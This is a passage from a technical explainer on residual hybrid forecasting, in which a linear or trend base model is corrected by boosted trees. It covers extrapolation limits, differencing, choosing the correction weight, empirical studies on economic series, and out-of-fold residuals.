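The first example with real data was predicting the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. Engineers know that strength is roughly proportional to the ratio of cement to water, so Zhang and colleagues added this ratio to the inputs. Two scenarios split the data at random, and four separated training from test data by strength or by the ratio. In one of the four, for example, the models trained on the 793 samples with a ratio below 2 and were tested on the other 237. The hybrid beat the forest in all six scenarios, again with by far the largest margins in the four that separated the data. In another of those four, the models trained on strengths above 25 and were tested on strengths of 25 or less, so the forest could not predict any of the test values.

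The second example is closest to ordinary forecasting. For each year from 2009 to 2015, the models were trained on earlier years and predicted corn yields in Iowa's counties from that year's soil and weather. Yields have risen for decades as seeds and farming methods improved, but a forest cannot predict a yield above the highest in its training data. Some years were also hotter and drier than any the models were trained on. In 2015 the forest's error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of a plain linear regression. The hybrid improved on the forest. The forecasts used weather up to September, so they could be made only around harvest time, not in spring.

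The Lasso also worked best with a heavier penalty inside the hybrid than alone, so the base model that forecasts best alone is not necessarily the best one to correct. In the concrete example, cross-validation chose an average penalty of 1.0 for the Lasso inside the hybrid and 0.08 for the Lasso alone. In one simulated data set, the penalties were 0.222 and 0.018. In that data set, the Lasso alone used five inputs, two of which had no effect on the outcome, while the hybrid's Lasso used three, all of which had an effect. This makes sense because the forest can fit the smaller effects, so the base needs to fit only the broad ones.

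The heavier penalty shrinks the slope of the trend, and the missing part of the slope goes into the residuals. The forest can recover it within the training data, but not beyond. If the shop's slope of 2 units per period shrank to 1.5, the forest would make up the other 0.5 per period only up to period 8, and the forecast for period 20 would be about 6 units too low. This cross-validation would not detect the error because it tests on random parts of the training data, almost entirely within the range of the inputs. A forecaster who trusts the trend can leave its coefficient out of the penalty.

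### When the trend has the wrong shape

A formula always gives a forecast beyond the data, but the forecast depends on the shape the forecaster chose. For example, between periods 1 and 8, a line that rises from 102 to 116 is never more than a quarter of a unit from an exponential curve with the same endpoints, so a forecaster could not tell from noisy sales data which is right. By period 20 the line has reached 140 and the curve 145, and by period 40 they are at 180 and 209.

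Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, found the same problem in 13 years of records on about 500,000 hard drives. Models with similar three-year forecasts gave fifteen-year survival probabilities up to 18 percentage points apart, and different assumptions about future trends in the fleet's failure rate changed those probabilities by up to 27 points. Only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old, so there was little data to show which long-range forecast was right. Adding flexibility by giving each drive model its own wear-out pattern improved the statistical score, but the forecasts exceeded the actual number of failures by 50–73%. With one pattern for all drive models and an allowance for good and bad years, the forecast total was 4% too low.

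The correction cannot repair a wrong trend because it is constant beyond the training data. Suppose the shop's true sales follow the exponential curve and the base model is a least-squares line. The line is only about 0.1 too low at period 8, so trees that use the period number would add roughly 0.1 to every later forecast, but by period 40 the line is 29 too low. Such trees can also make forecasts worse if sales in the last few periods were high by chance, because they will add that excess to every future forecast. Inputs that repeat, such as the month or the weekday, are safe because their future values have already occurred in the training data.

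The hybrid's forecast is also wrong when the trend changes, because the base model keeps extending the old trend. If the shop stops growing after period 8, ordinary sales stay at 114, but the hybrid forecasts 138 for period 20. A correction that depends only on promotions cannot respond to the change. Trees that use recent residuals could respond a little, but no residual in the training data was below −2, so they cannot lower the forecast by more than 2.

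The forecaster can limit the damage by refitting the base model often or by letting its slope depend mainly on recent data. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, compared ways of removing a trend from simulated series, using five forecasting models, including LightGBM. They measured error by MASE, the average error divided by the average period-to-period change in the training data. For series with a sudden change in level or slope halfway through, the average MASE was 1.56 with no adjustment, 1.24 after subtracting one straight line and 1.09 after subtracting a trend that could bend and was extended into the forecast at its latest slope. On a real series of US airport passengers, which rose steeply after the pandemic, both adjustments slightly raised the average MASE, from 3.50 to 3.66 with the straight line and 3.67 with the flexible trend.

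Another option is to use the formula only near the edge of the data. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, note that the assumptions behind a formula are hardest to justify where data are sparse. Their method uses a random forest within the range of the input. Near the edge, it converts the input and the outcome to a common scale and then uses a simple formula, because on that scale the link between extreme values is close to linear for a wide class of relationships. Their theory guarantees a small relative error for some distance beyond the data, depending on the distributions involved. The basic version handles one input, and the version for several inputs assumes that their effects add up.

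### Differencing, growth rates and linear leaves

Some forecasters avoid fitting a trend by *differencing*, which means training the trees to predict the change from the previous value and adding that change to the last known value. This is in effect a residual hybrid whose base forecast is "the same as last time", which requires no fitting. In the shop, sales rise by 2 in ordinary periods, rise by 10 when a promotion starts and fall by 6 when it ends. Trees can learn these three changes if their inputs show whether there is a promotion in this period and whether there was one in the previous period. Without a fitted trend line, adding the predicted changes to period 8's sales of 114 gives the correct forecasts of 116 for period 9 and 126 for period 10, when there is a promotion.

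Differencing lets a forest forecast sales above the highest level in its training data, but the forest still cannot forecast a larger change than it was trained on. Differencing also makes noise a bigger problem, because a chance error in one observation affects two differences.

Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, compared several targets for single regression trees on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. In about 76% of the series, the future values went outside the past range. The trees used the last five values to forecast six years ahead. In one variant, the tree predicts the next value minus the mean of those five, and in another it predicts the next value divided by that mean.

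| What the tree predicts | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Difference from the recent mean | 3.39 | 2.47 |
| Change from the previous year | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Ratio to the recent mean | 4.56 | 3.30 |

Here the recent mean serves as the base model. In the two rows that use it, the tree's inputs were also relative to that mean. In the row for yearly changes, the software differenced a series only when a statistical test indicated a need for it. A random forest that predicted the difference from the recent mean had a mean MASE of 3.17, better than ARIMA (3.40) and exponential smoothing (3.44), a method that gives recent observations more weight. On quarterly series, the two statistical methods were slightly better than the forest. Martínez and Frías did not test boosting.

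The choice between differencing and subtracting a fitted trend depends on the kind of trend. If the series returns to a fixed line after each shock, differencing discards how far it is from that line. If shocks are permanent, the line is misleading and the latest value is a better starting point. In Malla and Hu's simulated series with fixed trends, subtracting a line gave an average MASE of 1.95, against 2.08 for differencing and 2.79 for no adjustment. For series with permanent shocks, the averages were close, at 2.31, 2.51 and 2.46 respectively. But four of the five models could handle trends without help, so these averages probably understate how much trees gain from an adjustment.

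A *growth rate*, such as this month's sales divided by those of the same month last year, suits series that grow by a steady percentage and puts large and small series on the same scale. But in recursive forecasting, each ratio multiplies the errors in the previous ones, which made the error on one company's sales grow without limit in Islam and Mohammed's tests. Subtracting last year's value was more stable. It gave errors of 5–11% on four data sets, both one month and several months ahead, where the unadjusted trees had errors of 93% or more. This stability is easiest to get for horizons of up to a year, because last year's value is then an observation rather than a forecast.

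*Linear leaves* change the trees themselves by fitting a small regression to each group of observations instead of taking its average, so the prediction can keep rising beyond the data. *Gradient Boosting with Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (Shi, Li and Li, 2019) proposed this for boosting to improve accuracy and speed, and LightGBM offers it as an option. *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2025) found that a forest of such trees beat ordinary forests, the Lasso and XGBoost on 136 data sets, but it tested general accuracy, not extrapolation.

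Islam and Mohammed turned on LightGBM's linear leaves, but the error stayed at 99.9% when they trained the model to minimise absolute error. When they trained it to minimise squared error, the results depended heavily on the random seed, which only sets the software's random choices. The one-step error ranged from 26% to 70% across three seeds, and stronger penalties on the leaves did not make the results reliable. But this was an extreme test, with totals many times larger than any in the training data, and linear leaves may do better on a mild trend.

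A leaf's regression is fragile because it rests on few observations. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, give an example from professors' salaries in which one or two colleges largely determined the slope in a group. They tried limiting predictions to the range of the training outcomes, or holding them constant outside the range of the inputs. Across 52 data sets, this often reduced the error and seldom raised it by more than one or two per cent. But both methods bring back the ceiling or the flat line that linear leaves are meant to remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, fitting a probabilistic curve in each leaf. Far from the data, the curve returns to a default value and the stated uncertainty grows.

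A fitted base model is unnecessary in two common cases. If the series has no trend and future inputs stay within the range of past ones, the trees do not need to extrapolate. If the series has a trend but grows fairly steadily, and a recent value is available at the forecast origin, subtracting that value is usually enough. A fitted base model is more useful when the horizon is long or when growth depends on something the forecaster can specify, such as population. It is also needed when an input other than time leaves its past range, because differencing gives the trees no information about what happens at, for example, a price the shop has never charged.

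The forecaster can also use the data to choose how to adjust for the trend. Malla and Hu compared rules for making this choice, measuring how much higher each rule's MASE was than that of the best option for the series. The gap was 0.37 for trying every option on held-out data, 0.65 for a standard statistical test for the type of trend, and 0.93 for always differencing. With a single short series, however, the held-out stretch may be too short to pick the right option, so Malla and Hu recommend making no adjustment in that case. That advice suits models that handle trends themselves, but a forecaster who uses trees on a growing series still needs to remove the trend.

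## When does correcting the residuals reduce forecast error?

Leaving the trend to the base model avoids one large error, but the trees' correction can still make a forecast worse. The trees estimate the correction from noisy residuals, so it has its own error. The hybrid improves on the base model only if the pattern in the residuals is larger than this error.

### The gain condition

The residual for a future period has two parts:

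r = g + ε

Here g is the predictable part of the residual, the average for periods with the same inputs, and ε is noise with variance σ². For the bakery, g was −20 on weekdays, +60 on Saturdays and +40 on Sundays. Let G be the mean square of g. The bakery's G is (5 × 20² + 60² + 40²)/7, or about 1,029. Its square root is about 32, so the predictable part has a typical size of about 32 loaves a day.

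The trees estimate g with an error u, so the correction is g + u. Suppose that u averages zero, has variance v, and is independent of g and ε. The expected squared error is then

σ² + G without the correction

σ² + v with the full correction

The full correction therefore helps only if G is greater than v.

The forecaster can also add only a fraction w of the correction. The forecast error becomes (1 − w)g − wu + ε, and its expected square is

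σ² + (1 − w)²G + w²v

A small w leaves most of the pattern uncorrected, while a large w passes on most of the estimation error. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = G/(G + v)

The expected squared error at this weight is σ² + Gv/(G + v). Because Gv/(G + v) is smaller than both G and v, the best weight has a lower expected squared error than either the base model alone or the full correction.

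The table shows two cases, both with a noise variance of 100 and v = 4.

| Expected squared error | G = 9 | G = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 109 | 102 |
| Full correction | 104 | 104 |
| Half the correction | 103.25 | 101.5 |
| Best weight | 102.8 (w = 0.69) | 101.3 (w = 0.33) |

When G is 2, the full correction raises the error even though the pattern is real. When G is 9, the correction works well, but it reduces the squared error by less than 6%, or the root mean squared error by about 3%, because most of the error is noise that no correction can remove.

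The assumption that u averages zero rarely holds for boosted trees, because they start from a correction of zero and approach the pattern gradually. Stopping early is therefore a way of adding less than the full correction. In the promotion example, where every tree made the same split, M trees gave a share 1 − 0.9^M of the full correction. Eleven trees would apply a weight of 0.69 and four trees a weight of 0.34, close to the best weights in the table. With real data the match is only rough, because the trees differ from one another. If the correction is biased, the condition for full weight still holds when v is defined as the correction's mean squared distance from g, which includes the bias.

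The size of v depends on how flexible the correction is and how much data it is fitted to. For a linear regression with k coefficients and n observations, v is about kσ²/n. A noise variance of 100, 20 coefficients and 500 observations give the value of 4 used in the table. With the same noise variance and number of coefficients, the correction breaks even at about 220 observations if G is 9, but needs 1,000 if G is 2. Boosted trees have no fixed number of coefficients, but more splits still raise v and more data lower it.

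### Estimating the weight

No forecaster knows G or v, but data held out from fitting can supply an estimate of the best weight. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FreshCast*, use

ŵ = Σ r·d / Σ d²

where r is the base model's residual in each held-out period and d is the correction. They then limit ŵ to between 0 and 1. This is the slope from regressing the residuals on the corrections. Under the assumptions above, r·d averages G and d² averages G + v, so the formula estimates G/(G + v). A slope above 0.5 means that the full correction helps. A slope between 0 and 0.5 means that only a reduced correction does.

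He and colleagues also prove that an estimated weight makes forecasts worse than no correction exactly when its distance from w* is greater than w* itself. In practice, this means a weight more than twice w*, such as any weight above 0.67 when G is 2.

The estimate is easy to get wrong when the pattern is weak. With G = 2 and 100 held-out periods, the standard error of ŵ is about 0.41, so the estimate exceeds 0.67 about one time in five. With 1,000 periods, the standard error is 0.13 and the chance of exceeding 0.67 is below 1%. He and colleagues get a large sample by pooling all the series in a data set, with 100 forecast origins for each.

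The base models in the tests are ten existing forecasters, mostly neural networks, which were trained and then left unchanged. The second step makes its own forecast from a weighted average of what followed similar stretches of the past, rather than from boosted trees. The correction is the gap between this forecast and the base forecast, multiplied by a weight estimated on held-out data. Across 812 combinations of forecaster, data set, input length and horizon, the weighted correction reduced the squared error in 782 and raised it in 10. In the other 20, the estimated weight was zero. In the worst case, the error rose by 3.0% because the estimated weight was 0.87, while the best weight in the later test period was 0.24.

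When there is too little data to estimate a weight, a reasonable default is one half. Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, study a small linear regression and a larger one with extra inputs that truly matter, but only weakly. With one extra input, the best weight on the larger model's forecast is S/(1 + S), where

S = n·b²·s²/σ²

Here b is the coefficient on the extra input and s² is the input's variance. Since b²s² is G and σ²/n is v, S is G/v, and the weight is the same as before. At S = 1 the two models are equally accurate, and the best forecast is their plain average. For a hybrid, that average is the base forecast plus half the correction.

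Adding half the correction forecasts better than adding none or all of it whenever G and v are within a factor of three of each other, as they are in both columns of the table. In simulations and economic applications, Clark and McCracken found that averaging two models' forecasts very often beat both, though usually by little, and that equal weights typically did at least as well as more complicated ones. In their earlier simulations, inflation depended on the gap between actual and potential output, but the effect was weak enough that a model without the gap often forecast inflation as well as the true model did.

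### Uncorrelated residuals can still be predictable

Forecasters often check whether the base model's residuals are correlated with their own past values or with the inputs. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so uncorrelated residuals may still be predictable.

Suppose the bakery's mornings are equally often 10°C, 20°C and 30°C, and the residuals at those temperatures average −3, +6 and −3 loaves. The rise from cold to mild mornings cancels the fall from mild to hot ones, so the residuals have zero correlation with temperature, and a linear regression on them would have a slope of zero. A tree that splits at 15°C and 25°C recovers all three averages. Here G is (9 + 36 + 9)/3, or 18.

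Patterns that depend on a combination of inputs can also be hard to find. Suppose sales run 5 loaves above the base forecast on dry holidays and rainy school days, and 5 below it on rainy holidays and dry school days. If all four kinds of day are equally common, neither rain nor holidays has any effect on average, so a method that tests one input at a time will find nothing. A tree with two levels of questions can represent the pattern, but the fitting algorithm may miss it because no single first question reduces the squared error.

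The best possible correction is g, the expected residual given everything known at the forecast origin. The theorem on this "oracle correction" in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) covers any starting forecast, including an average of several. For a linear base model, G is the squared error of the best linear forecast minus that of the best forecast, linear or nonlinear, from the same inputs. Kauppi and Virtanen (2018) compare these two errors in *Boosting Non-linear Predictability of Macroeconomic Time Series*.

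This difference is often small because many curved relationships are close to straight over the range that the data cover. Predictability also fades as the horizon lengthens, which limits how much any model can gain. If the best possible forecast explains 10% of a series' variance and the best linear forecast explains 8%, G is 2% of the variance, or about 2.2% of the linear model's squared error. Kauppi and Virtanen give this small difference as one reason why linear models so often beat flexible ones in forecasting. With a limited sample, a forecaster can estimate the best line more accurately than the best curve, and when the two are close, that accuracy matters more than capturing the curve.

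### A test on 128 US economic series

Kauppi and Virtanen tested whether a correction improves on a linear model for 128 monthly US series, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. They fit the correction with boosted splines instead of trees. A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end.

They compared three methods, all of which predict a series from up to 12 of its own past values. The linear model is an autoregression fitted separately for each horizon from 1 to 12 months, and a statistical criterion sets how many past values it uses. Boosting alone fits splines to the series itself. The residual hybrid, which they call "two-stage boosting", fits splines to the linear model's residuals. Each boosting step fits a curve to each past value separately and adds a tenth of the best-fitting curve to the sum of those from earlier steps. Cross-validation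 determines the number of steps.

Kauppi and Virtanen first ran the methods on simulated series of 500 observations, for which they could calculate the best possible forecast. The table shows four of the six processes. In the threshold process, each value is noise plus a multiple of the previous value. The multiple is −0.5 if the previous value is at most 0.5, and 0.9 if it is higher. The linear process uses coefficients estimated from US employment data. All figures are squared errors as a percentage of the linear model's.

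| Process | Horizon | Best possible | Boosting alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Threshold | 6 | 98.7 | 101.0 | 100.6 |
| Curved, one past value | 1 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 74.0 |
| Curved, one past value | 6 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Curved, two past values | 1 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Curved, two past values | 6 | 61.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| Linear | 1 | 100.0 | 101.9 | 100.2 |
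| Linear | 6 | 100.0 | 101.5 | 100.6 |

With the linear model's error set to 100, G is the gap between 100 and the best possible error, expressed as a percentage. For the threshold process, G is 32% at a horizon of 1, and the hybrid recovers about three quarters of it. At a horizon of 5, the best possible error is 96.5 and the hybrid's is 99.7, so the hybrid is about as accurate as the linear model when G is about 3.5%. At a horizon of 6, G is only 1.3% and the hybrid is worse than the linear model.

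When the process was linear, the hybrid lost less than 1% at every horizon, while boosting alone lost up to 2.2%. The hybrid started with the right formula, and cross-validation usually stopped the correction early. Boosting alone did slightly better on the curved processes. Kauppi and Virtanen suggest that the linear model may use past values that don't matter, and the correction must then undo their effect.

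The real forecasts cover 1999 to 2016. Kauppi and Virtanen refitted the models once a year on all the data to date, which was 480 to 684 months for most series. They measured accuracy by the out-of-sample R², the share of the variance that the forecasts account for. Forecasts with an R² of zero are no more accurate than always forecasting the average.

| Horizon in months | Linear model | Boosting alone | Hybrid | Series where the hybrid beat the linear model |
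|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 77 of 128 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 65 of 128 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 72 of 128 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 61 of 128 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 61 of 128 |

Boosting alone was the least accurate method on average at every horizon, and it beat the linear model in only 37% of cases. Adding the linear base model therefore improved the boosted forecasts much more than the correction improved the linear ones. A rise in R² from 0.40 to 0.41 removes less than 2% of the remaining squared error.

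Across all 12 horizons, the hybrid had a lower error than the linear model in 52% of cases and a higher error in 48%, so Kauppi and Virtanen's conclusion that the hybrid is rarely less accurate holds only if one ignores small differences. At 12 months, its R² was on average 0.05 higher than the linear model's for the 61 series where it was better, and 0.05 lower for the other 67. The comparison by series favors the hybrid more. It was more accurate at ten or more of the 12 horizons for 28 series, and the linear model was more accurate at that many horizons for 10.

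### The 2008 crisis and the skip rule

Much of the hybrid's poor performance came from the financial crisis. In the forecasts for 1999 to 2007, the hybrid had a higher average R² than the linear model at every horizon. The hybrid was more accurate at ten or more horizons for 30 series, and the linear model was for 4.

In 2008, some series reached values that had almost never occurred in the training data. A spline keeps curving beyond its last data point, so the corrections overshot and pushed the forecasts further from the normal range. The linear model reacted less strongly. Housing forecasts were affected most. Before the crisis, boosting had reduced their squared error by up to 25% at longer horizons, but after 2008 the boosted forecasts were worse than the linear ones.

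Kauppi and Virtanen then tried using the linear forecast alone whenever the correction would need to extrapolate. With this rule, the hybrid's R² at 12 months rose from 0.35 to 0.37, against 0.36 for the linear model. The hybrid now beat the linear model for 83 series at 1 month and 74 at 6 months, and the linear model was better at ten or more horizons for only 3 series.

The rule is sensible, but its test was easy because Kauppi and Virtanen devised it after seeing the forecasts fail in 2008 and then measured its benefit on those same forecasts. The rule also matters less for trees, because their correction stays constant outside the range of the training data and so cannot overshoot in this way. A tree's correction at the edge of that range can still be wrong, since it may rest on only a few extreme observations, so skipping it there does little harm.

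Past accuracy gave little indication of which series would benefit from a correction. Boosting had also been more accurate before the crisis for about 60% of the series where it was more accurate from 2009 to 2015. Kauppi and Virtanen take this as a sign that some series have lasting nonlinear patterns. But before the crisis the hybrid was more accurate in 56% of all combinations of series and horizon, so an overlap of 60% is close to what chance would produce.

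### One correction for each horizon

The linear model in these tests was fitted separately for each horizon. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts*, run a single autoregression recursively for all horizons, then boost on its h-period-ahead errors to get one correction for each horizon h. At each boosting step, they fit a smooth surface for every possible pair of past values, keep the pair that fits best, and add a fraction of its prediction to the correction.

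The learner is again a spline, but each spline uses two past values, so it can fit patterns that depend on their combination. If the true pattern depends on a combination of three or more past values, the method stays biased however long the series is.

Ben Taieb and Hyndman run only a linear model recursively to limit how errors build up over the horizon. When a flexible model is run recursively, an error in the first step feeds into the second, and a steep or curved model can amplify it. At a horizon of two, recursion on a curved relationship causes a bias of about half the noise variance times the curvature. Separate flexible models for each horizon avoid this amplification and bias, but each has to learn the whole relationship, which raises the variance, while the hybrid's correction has to learn only what the linear model missed.

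They checked this reasoning by simulating 1,000 series each from a linear and a nonlinear process, with 50, 100 or 400 observations. They compared a neural network that forecast recursively with one fitted separately for each horizon. Variance was roughly ten times the squared bias with 50 or 100 observations, and about three times with 400.

On the nonlinear process, the hybrid had lower variance than both the recursive network and the separate networks. With 50 or 100 observations, its bias was only slightly higher, so its forecasts were better. With 400 observations, its bias grew, and it did about as well as the recursive network and better than the separate networks. On the linear process, its variance was similar to the recursive network's and lower than that of the separate networks.

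Ben Taieb and Hyndman then tested the method on series from two forecasting competitions, M3 and NN5. They removed the seasonal pattern from each series first and restored it afterwards. They measured accuracy with the symmetric percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the actual value and the forecast.

| Data | Recursive network | Separate networks | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
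| M3: 339 monthly series of 117–126 observations, 18 months ahead | 11.93 | 12.63 | 11.70 |
| NN5: 111 daily series of 735 observations, 56 days ahead | 22.75 | 21.86 | 21.51 |

The hybrid had the lowest average error on both sets, about 2% below that of the better network on each. On M3, it was the least accurate of the three at a horizon of one month (7.47 against 7.41 and 7.30), and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons. The recursive network was more accurate than the separate networks on the short M3 series but less accurate on the longer NN5 series, so it is useful that the hybrid does not require the forecaster to choose between the two approaches.

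These comparisons leave out the most important competitor, the linear autoregression without a correction. The hybrid may have beaten the networks only because its base model was linear, in which case the splines added little. Kauppi and Virtanen (2021) make such a comparison on the 128 US series in the journal version of their paper. They started from a recursive autoregression, as Ben Taieb and Hyndman do, and then boosted its residuals. The average R² was 0.37 at 6 months and 0.30 at 12 months, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for plain linear models fitted for each horizon. The recursive base forecasts were notably worse than the ones fitted per horizon, and the correction did not make up the difference.

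### Where the correction has little to gain

The gains in these studies were smallest where the relationship was close to linear. With the skip rule, Kauppi and Virtanen's correction helped output and income series the most, raising their average R² at 6 months from 0.20 to 0.27, while the average for price series stayed at 0.61. But how close a series is to linear can depend on how the forecaster prepares it. Most of the price series had been differenced twice before modelling. When Kauppi and Virtanen (2021) differenced such series only once, boosting alone was most accurate in 65% of cases and the linear model in 17%. The second differencing had probably removed a pattern that the splines could use.

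A correction needs more nonlinear structure to reduce forecast error when the series is short. Kauppi and Virtanen (2021) repeated their simulations with 200 to 1,000 observations. On the linear process, boosting alone had about 10% more squared error than the linear model with 200 observations, compared with about 2% more with 500. But when G was more than 10% of the linear model's error, both boosting methods beat the linear model at every sample size. Because v is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, a break-even point of about 3.5% at 500 observations suggests about 15% for ten years of monthly data. Few economic series are likely to have that much nonlinear structure left after a linear fit. A forecaster with many similar short series can reduce v by fitting one correction to all of them, if they share the same pattern.

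A base model that already captures most of the structure also leaves less to correct. In He and colleagues' tests, correction reduced squared error by an average of 14.0% when the base forecasters used the last 96 observations as input, and by 5.7% when they used the last 720, which covered more of the daily and weekly cycles. Estimating the weight also mattered more with the longer input. Replacing the base forecast with the second forecast, equivalent to a weight of 1, reduced the error by 13.4% with the short input but only 3.6% with the long input.

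A large gain from the correction can be a sign of a weak base model. On hourly traffic data, the correction used by He and colleagues reduced the squared error of a simple linear forecaster by 36%, from 0.626 to 0.400. It reduced the error of a stronger neural network by only 9%, from 0.424 to 0.384, but the network's corrected forecasts were still more accurate.

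## How does the second stage overfit, and what limits it?

Adding more boosted trees keeps reducing the error on the training residuals, even if those residuals are pure noise. In a hybrid, the residuals are mostly noise because the base model has already removed the strongest patterns.

### Chance patterns

Suppose a base model leaves nothing predictable in its residuals, and the second model is trained on 100 of them with 100 unrelated inputs. Each input's correlation with the residuals is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the strongest of the 100 has an expected size of about 0.27. A regression on that input alone would remove about 7% (0.27²) of the squared error in the training data. On new data it would add about 7%, because the whole correction is estimation error. With 1,000 residuals, the strongest chance correlation is about 0.09 and the added error is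 below 1%.

Trees have more candidates to search through than this regression. A single split can go in up to 99 places on each of 100 inputs, which makes up to 9,900 candidates, and boosting repeats the search in every round. Choosing the candidate that best fits the training residuals also favours the most flexible one. In each round, Goulet Coulombe's boosting method chooses between a small tree and a one-variable linear step. One version chooses whichever has the lower error on observations left out of that round's fit.

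Persistent noise is harder to recognise, because many rows may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, simulated 240 data sets of 96 countries over 16 years. Each country had its own lasting level, but labels such as its region had no effect. A test that shuffled the labels separately within each year wrongly found an effect in 74% of the data sets, compared with 4% when the test kept each country's label the same in all years. Trees that group rows by region will likewise treat a country that stays above its forecast for 16 years as 16 observations, though it is closer to one.

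### Residuals that are too small

A base model follows some of the noise in its own training data, which is why its residuals there are smaller than its errors on new data. For a linear regression of the right form, the residual of observation i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), where σ² is the noise variance. The error for a new outcome with the same inputs has variance σ²(1 + hᵢ). Here hᵢ is the observation's *leverage*, the amount by which its own prediction rises when its outcome rises by one unit. The average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations, which gives these average variances as multiples of σ²:

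| Coefficients | Observations | In-sample residuals | Errors on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.996 | 1.004 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row the regression fits every observation exactly, and the trees have nothing to learn from.

The base model also fits part of the pattern that the trees should find. Suppose a bakery chain has hundreds of shops, and the base model predicts each shop's sales as its average over two past days. Half the days are wet, at random, and rain lowers sales by 20 loaves. If a shop had one wet day and one dry day, the residuals are −10 on the wet day and +10 on the dry day. If both days had the same weather, the residuals are zero. The average residual is therefore −5 on wet days and +5 on dry days, so the trees estimate a rain effect of 10 loaves, half the true one.

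For a linear regression, a simple formula corrects this without any refitting:

leave-one-out residual = e / (1 − h)

where e is the ordinary residual and h the leverage. The result is exactly the error that the regression would have made on that observation if it had been fitted to all the others. Each of the chain's days has a leverage of one half, so the formula doubles every residual, and the trees recover the full 20 loaves.

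Hybrids that use recent residuals as inputs have a further problem if the second model trains on in-sample residuals but receives the base model's actual forecast errors in use. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026) describes a volatility-forecasting hybrid with this mismatch, in which the second model is a neural network. When the base model has 10 coefficients fitted to 40 observations, its forecast errors are typically 29% larger than its in-sample residuals. If the noise is normal, about 13% of the forecast errors would then exceed a tree threshold that 5% of the training residuals exceed in size, so boosted trees would apply their corrections for unusual errors far too often.

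The gap between in-sample and out-of-sample residuals can be much wider for flexible base models. Guo used a random forest to predict yearly changes in the energy intensity of 199 countries. Its in-sample residuals had a root mean squared error of 0.030 to 0.035, compared with 0.063 to 0.067 for residuals from trees or forests that were not trained on the observation.

### Out-of-fold residuals

The general remedy is to compute each residual from a base model that was not fitted to that observation. It comes from *stacking*, in which one model learns from the predictions of others. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses the standard method, with XGBoost as the second model. It splits the training data into five parts, or folds, and predicts each fold with base models fitted to the other four. Statisticians use the same technique,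 called *cross-fitting*, when they estimate a treatment effect by regressing one set of residuals on another. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) describes that procedure.

For a forecasting hybrid, the steps are:

1. Divide the training period into consecutive blocks, for example five.
2. For each block, fit the base model again without that block. Also leave out any observation whose inputs or outcome overlap with it, such as the following week if the model uses last week's sales.
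3. Forecast the block with this model, at the horizon the hybrid will be used for, and subtract the forecasts from the observed values.
4. Pool the residuals from all the blocks and fit the trees to them.
5. Fit the base model once more, to the whole training period, and add the trees' correction to its forecasts.

Data reserved for the final test must stay out of all five steps.

A rolling version of step 2 fits the base model only to the data before each block. This suits a base model with a trend, because a forecast extrapolates the trend, whereas a line fitted to data on both sides of a block only interpolates. However, the first block yields no residuals, and the early base models are fitted to little data.

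Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORA*, used the version with blocks to correct neural network forecasters. They divided the later half of the training period into four blocks and refitted each network four times, each time leaving out one block and everything that overlapped it. They used the refitted networks only to produce residuals and the original network to make the forecasts. The correction used linear regressions rather than trees, and it lowered the squared error in 96% of 288 test settings. They did not try in-sample residuals, so this result does not show how much the refitting contributed.

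Step 5 leaves a small mismatch because the final base model is fitted to more data than the models that produced the residuals. With 10 coefficients and 40 observations, each model in a five-fold scheme is fitted to 32 observations. Its errors have a variance of about 1.31σ², compared with 1.25σ² for the final model, which is a far smaller gap than the one between 0.75σ² and 1.25σ². The residuals in each block also share the errors of that block's base model, which adds to the mismatch. Trees that can split on the period number will fit those shared errors as though they were a pattern, so the period number is best left out.

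Giving the trees the out-of-fold base forecast as an input can also teach them a relationship that does not exist in actual use. Suppose the base model forecasts each observation with the average of all the others. The higher an outcome is, the lower the average of the others, so the trees would learn that a low base forecast means a large positive residual. The effect is strongest when the forecaster leaves out one observation at a time and weakens with larger held-out blocks.

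The most direct comparison of in-sample and out-of-fold residuals uses random forests in both steps. A forest provides out-of-fold predictions without any extra training, because each tree is trained on only a sample of the data. An observation's *out-of-bag* prediction averages only the trees that did not train on it. *Boosting Random Forests to Reduce Bias* (Ghosal and Hooker, 2018) fitted a second forest to the residuals of a first on 11 public data sets, once with out-of-bag and once with in-sample residuals. The table shows how much the second forest reduced the squared error on test data for five of these data sets.

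| Data set | Out-of-bag residuals | In-sample residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| Concrete strength | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| House prices | 25.5% | 21.9% |
| White wine quality | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Crime in communities | 3.0% | 3.0% |

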